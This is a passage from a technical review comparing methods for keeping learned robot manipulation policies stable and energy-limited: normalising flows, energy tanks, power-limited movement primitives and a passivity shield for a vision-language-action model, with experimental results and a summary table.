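The stability proof applies to all 60 trials. A stable robot can still fail by coming to rest against the surface beside the hole, so the guarantee makes failures more predictable but not necessarily less frequent.

The convex bowl also restricts the policy, because its force never has a component pointing away from the goal. If a ledge lies between the tool and the goal, the policy cannot back the tool out from behind it. Similarly, a maze channel that doubled back from its exit could trap the peg. Khader and colleagues add that the proof does not cover repetitive motions or a sequence of different bowls.

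Khader, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Stable Normalizing-Flow Control for Robotic Manipulation*, use a less restrictive shape. A normalising flow is a neural network that stretches and bends space without folding it, so no two positions end up in the same place. The policy attaches an ordinary spring and damper to the tool in this bent space. If the network φ moves position x to y, the goal to y_goal, and stretches space by a factor J at x, the force in one direction is

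F = −JK(y − y_goal) − J²Dv

Only the goal maps to y_goal, so the energy still has a single lowest point. But its slopes can bend, and in principle they can lead the tool away from the goal and around an obstacle.

The guarantee covers only the finished policy. Training used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, which added random forces to the commands, and the proof does not apply to those forces.

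On a simulated peg task, the flow policy reached a steady 90% success rate after 63 iterations when the random forces used for exploration started at about 1 newton. An ordinary network did not reach that level in 100 iterations with the same random forces. It needed random forces of 3 newtons to learn about as quickly, and its joint torques then averaged 2.6 newton-metres, compared with 0.9 for the flow policy. When the random forces were equal, the two policies used almost the same torque. The flow policy's lower torque therefore came from exploring with smaller random forces, and it does not show that the finished policy presses more gently.

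On a real robot arm, the flow policy learned to fit a gear onto a shaft with 2 mm of clearance, reaching 90% success after about 50 iterations. The researchers did not try the ordinary network on the arm because they saw no obvious way to guard against its unpredictable early motion. The flow policy took roughly four times as much computation as a standard one, so they had to use a smaller network to run it in real time.

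### Ending an episode when the tank is empty

*Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* leaves the network's form unrestricted and limits the energy its motors can deliver. At each update, the computer multiplies the torque τ of each motor by the angle through which its joint turns before the next update:

ΔE = τ(q_next − q)

A torque of 2 newton-metres that turns a joint by 0.1 radians therefore uses 0.2 joules. This figure is exact at any sampling period if the torque stays constant between updates. The tank does not refill when the motors as a whole absorb energy, so this method is stricter than one that adds back the energy a spring or damper takes in.

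The researchers also propose choosing the energy budget by running a trained policy 100 times without a limit and recording the most energy it uses in any run. If an energy tank of about that size later runs empty, the robot has probably met something unusual.

During training, an episode ends when the energy tank is empty, so the policy loses any reward it could still have earned. This works only if the reward is never negative. If the reward were −1 per step, a policy that emptied the tank at step 10 would total −10, while one that continued for 500 steps would total −500, so training would favour wasting energy.

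One trial used a simulated pendulum, in which a motor has to swing a rod upright and hold it there. Some policies had an energy tank, whose budget was the most energy that an ordinary policy had used after training. Averaged over five random seeds, the policies with the tank reached the same return and position error as the ordinary ones, used less energy and moved more smoothly. They learned more slowly, because an empty tank often cut their exploration short. During training, the ordinary policies sometimes used almost 50 times as much energy.

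This supports the idea that a policy can learn to use energy sparingly when its energy is limited. But the pendulum task involves no contact, so it does not test whether a policy would learn when to use the extra energy it may need to free a jammed part.

The study's contact task was opening a door, also in simulation. Here the tank was active only after training, on a policy that other researchers had trained. An external force disturbed the arm enough to empty the tank. Energy use stopped at the budget with the tank and kept rising without it. The results do not include how often the door opened under the disturbance. In this design, an empty tank sets the policy's torque to zero, so reaching the limit would also stop the task.

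### Whether a limit in training teaches economy

Zhang and colleagues object that training with an active tank teaches passivity only indirectly. The pendulum results partly answer this objection, since indirect learning did reduce energy use in one simple task. A stronger concern is that a filter may keep information about violations from reaching the learning algorithm, depending on what the filter changes.

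Suppose the policy commands a spring force of 30 newtons and a filter reduces it to 10. The tool moves as if the policy had commanded 10 newtons, so the reward is the same and training does not favour the smaller command. If someone later removes the filter, the robot pushes with the full 30 newtons. Ending the episode when the tank is empty does not hide the excess, because the motors deliver the full commanded force until then and the policy loses its future reward.

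Violations end the episode in the maze study too, so the methods are more alike than they appear from the objection. The main addition in the maze study is the safety critic.

*Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* argues that ending the episode restores the Markov property, meaning that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. But as in the maze study, the end of an episode depends on the tank's level, which the policy does not receive. The pendulum study mentions a more direct solution, adding the level to the policy's inputs, but does not use it because the policy might then need retuning.

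The maze reward is negative at every step before the exit bonus, so a policy that rarely reaches the exit could raise its return by breaking an energy limit early. The safety critic and recovery policy work against this incentive, but the incentive may still have made learning harder under the tightest limits.

A direct test would train policies with the same reward and budget in three ways: with a filter that reduces commands, with episodes that end when the energy tank is empty, and with a safety critic as well. Running the trained policies without a limit would then show which had learned to use less energy. Neither study made this comparison.

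### Planned motions with a power limit

Huang and colleagues' 2025 study of contact safety combines a filter with a penalty. The filter reduces excessive commands, but exceeding the power limit also lowers the reward and may end the episode, so the excess still affects learning.

Their policy adjusts a planned path instead of commanding each step separately. The path is a movement primitive, a weighted sum of smooth curves:

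y(s) = w₁b₁(s) + w₂b₂(s) + …

Here s runs from 0 at the start of the motion to 1 at the end. PPO trains the policy to adjust the weights, and changing one weight bends a whole stretch of the path. An impedance controller then follows the path, while the energy layer multiplies its command by

γ = min(1, P_max/P, E/(PΔt))

P is the size of the power the command would deliver, P_max is the power limit, E is the energy left in the tank, and Δt is the time between updates. The first fraction limits power as the maze's passivity filter does. The second reduces any command that would take more energy than the tank holds.

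The researchers first trained a simulated arm to push a box, using planned or step-by-step commands, each with and without the tank. Policies that used planned motions with the tank learned quickly and steadily and had the lowest peak power. Step-by-step policies learned more slowly with the tank, and their training was the most erratic without it. This supports the diagnosis for power, since the tank suppressed bursts of power during exploration. The limit may have done little harm because the boxes were so light. At the highest friction in the study, sliding the heavier box takes only about half a newton.

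For the maze task, the researchers trained the policies only in straight corridors, then ran them in an unfamiliar maze about 1 metre long, with bends of 20 to 45 degrees and changes in height. Both policies on the real arm had the same power limit.

| Measure on the real arm | Planned motions | Step-by-step commands |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 89% | 60% |
| Force exceeded only 5% of the time | 8.5 N | 11.2 N |
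| Jerk | 1.85 m/s³ | 2.70 m/s³ |
| Time above the power limit | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Share of the course covered in a fixed time | 0.70 | 0.76 |

These results suggest that planned motions make contact smoother, but the controllers also differed. The policy with planned motions used an impedance controller, while the other commanded velocities. The results do not measure the effect of the tank, because both policies had one.

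Huang and colleagues conclude that the tank reliably enforced the power limit, but both policies exceeded it some of the time. This may be because the layer limits the commanded power, while the researchers measured power from the force at the wrist. A moving arm can deliver energy even after the commanded force drops to zero. For example, a 2 kg tool moving at 10 cm per second delivers up to 0.7 watts from its own momentum when it hits a surface with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre.

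### A passivity shield for a vision-language-action model

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. It usually learns from demonstrations and responds more slowly than forces change during contact. *PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026) uses such a model to propose how the robot should yield to contact, and places a shield between the proposal and the arm.

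The arm uses admittance control, which measures the contact force f and calculates how the tool should move in response:

M(dv/dt) + Dv + Kx = f

M is a virtual mass, and x and v are the tool's position and velocity relative to a reference position. At 250 updates a second, the shield restricts M, D and K to preset ranges and limits how fast M can grow for a given amount of damping. It then charges an energy tank for any increase in mass or stiffness:

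A = ½ΔM v_max² + ½ΔK x_max²

The bounds v_max and x_max are the largest speed and displacement the designer expects. If x_max is 2 cm, raising the stiffness from 300 to 1,000 newtons per metre requires 0.14 joules, and the shield adds a 20% margin. If the tank holds too little energy, the shield applies only part of the change. A separate monitor slows or stops the robot when the contact force or torque is too high.

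Cao and colleagues tested the shield with 1,000 proposals designed to break its condition on mass and damping. About half broke the condition without the shield, and none did with it. As with the maze's passivity filter, this mainly confirms that the software enforces its own equations.

A more informative test, run in simulation, compared the same model with and without safety projection, the part of the shield that corrects commands. The model π0.5 completed 38 of 144 trials in both cases, but projection reduced the number of trials that broke limits on force, torque or passivity from 18 to 6. With another model, OpenVLA, projection raised the share of trials within the limits from 73% to 83%. OpenVLA's success rate was below 1% either way, so its result is little evidence of whether projection reduces success.

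PaCo-VLA succeeded in 74% of the same 144 trials and had no unsafe ones. The shield alone cannot explain this advantage, because the model also controlled the arm differently. In a comparison with conventional controllers, PaCo-VLA had the highest success rate, 32%, but the lowest share of safe trials, 95%. None of its trials broke the passivity condition, so the unsafe ones must have exceeded a force or torque limit.

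The mathematical guarantee, like the theorem of Dinc and colleagues, leaves out the energy that the controller delivers by moving the reference position. It also allows a small numerical error at every update. At 250 updates per second, an error of 0.001 joules per update would add up to 0.25 joules per second.

On a real arm, PaCo-VLA inserted a connector in 27 of 30 trials. A controller with an energy tank succeeded in 18, and one with the shield but no information from images or language succeeded in 11. No trial reached the force limits. All three controllers had some form of protection, so the comparison tests the value of the model's proposals more than that of the shield. The later chapters of Zhang's thesis also move from reinforcement learning to vision-language-action models, using a vision-language model to guide the arm's compliance.

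### Comparing the guarantees and their costs

If a policy completes a task on a real robot, its built-in limit is loose enough for that task. To check that the stability or energy guarantee holds, researchers would need to disturb the robot during contact or measure energy at the tool. Huang and colleagues came closest to this by measuring power at the wrist.

| Approach | What it guarantees | Main assumptions | Cost or restriction | Result on a real robot |
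|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of springs and dampers | Stability and passivity in every trial, including training | Continuous control, gravity compensation, passive objects | One fixed goal; the simulated peg task needed an informed start | 11 of 15 peg insertions when training stopped |
| Energy shaping | The same, for any network weights | The same, with no noise in the commands | Cannot push away from the goal; no repetitive motions | Peg success fell from 100% to 33% as starting positions spread |
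| Normalising flow | Stability and passivity of the finished policy | The same, with no noise in the commands | No guarantee in training; about four times the computation | 90% success in gear assembly |
| Tank that ends the episode | A limit on the energy the motors deliver | Constant torque between updates, accurate joint readings | Slower learning; the task stops when the tank is empty | None |
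| Movement primitives with a tank | A limit on commanded power and energy | Commanded power matches power at the contact | A fixed budget can be too cautious | 89% success in the maze; above the power limit 2.3% of the time |
| Shield on a vision-language-action model | A limit on energy from changes in stiffness and virtual mass | Fixed reference, motion within preset bounds, small numerical errors | No measured loss of success for π0.5 in simulation | 27 of 30 connector insertions |
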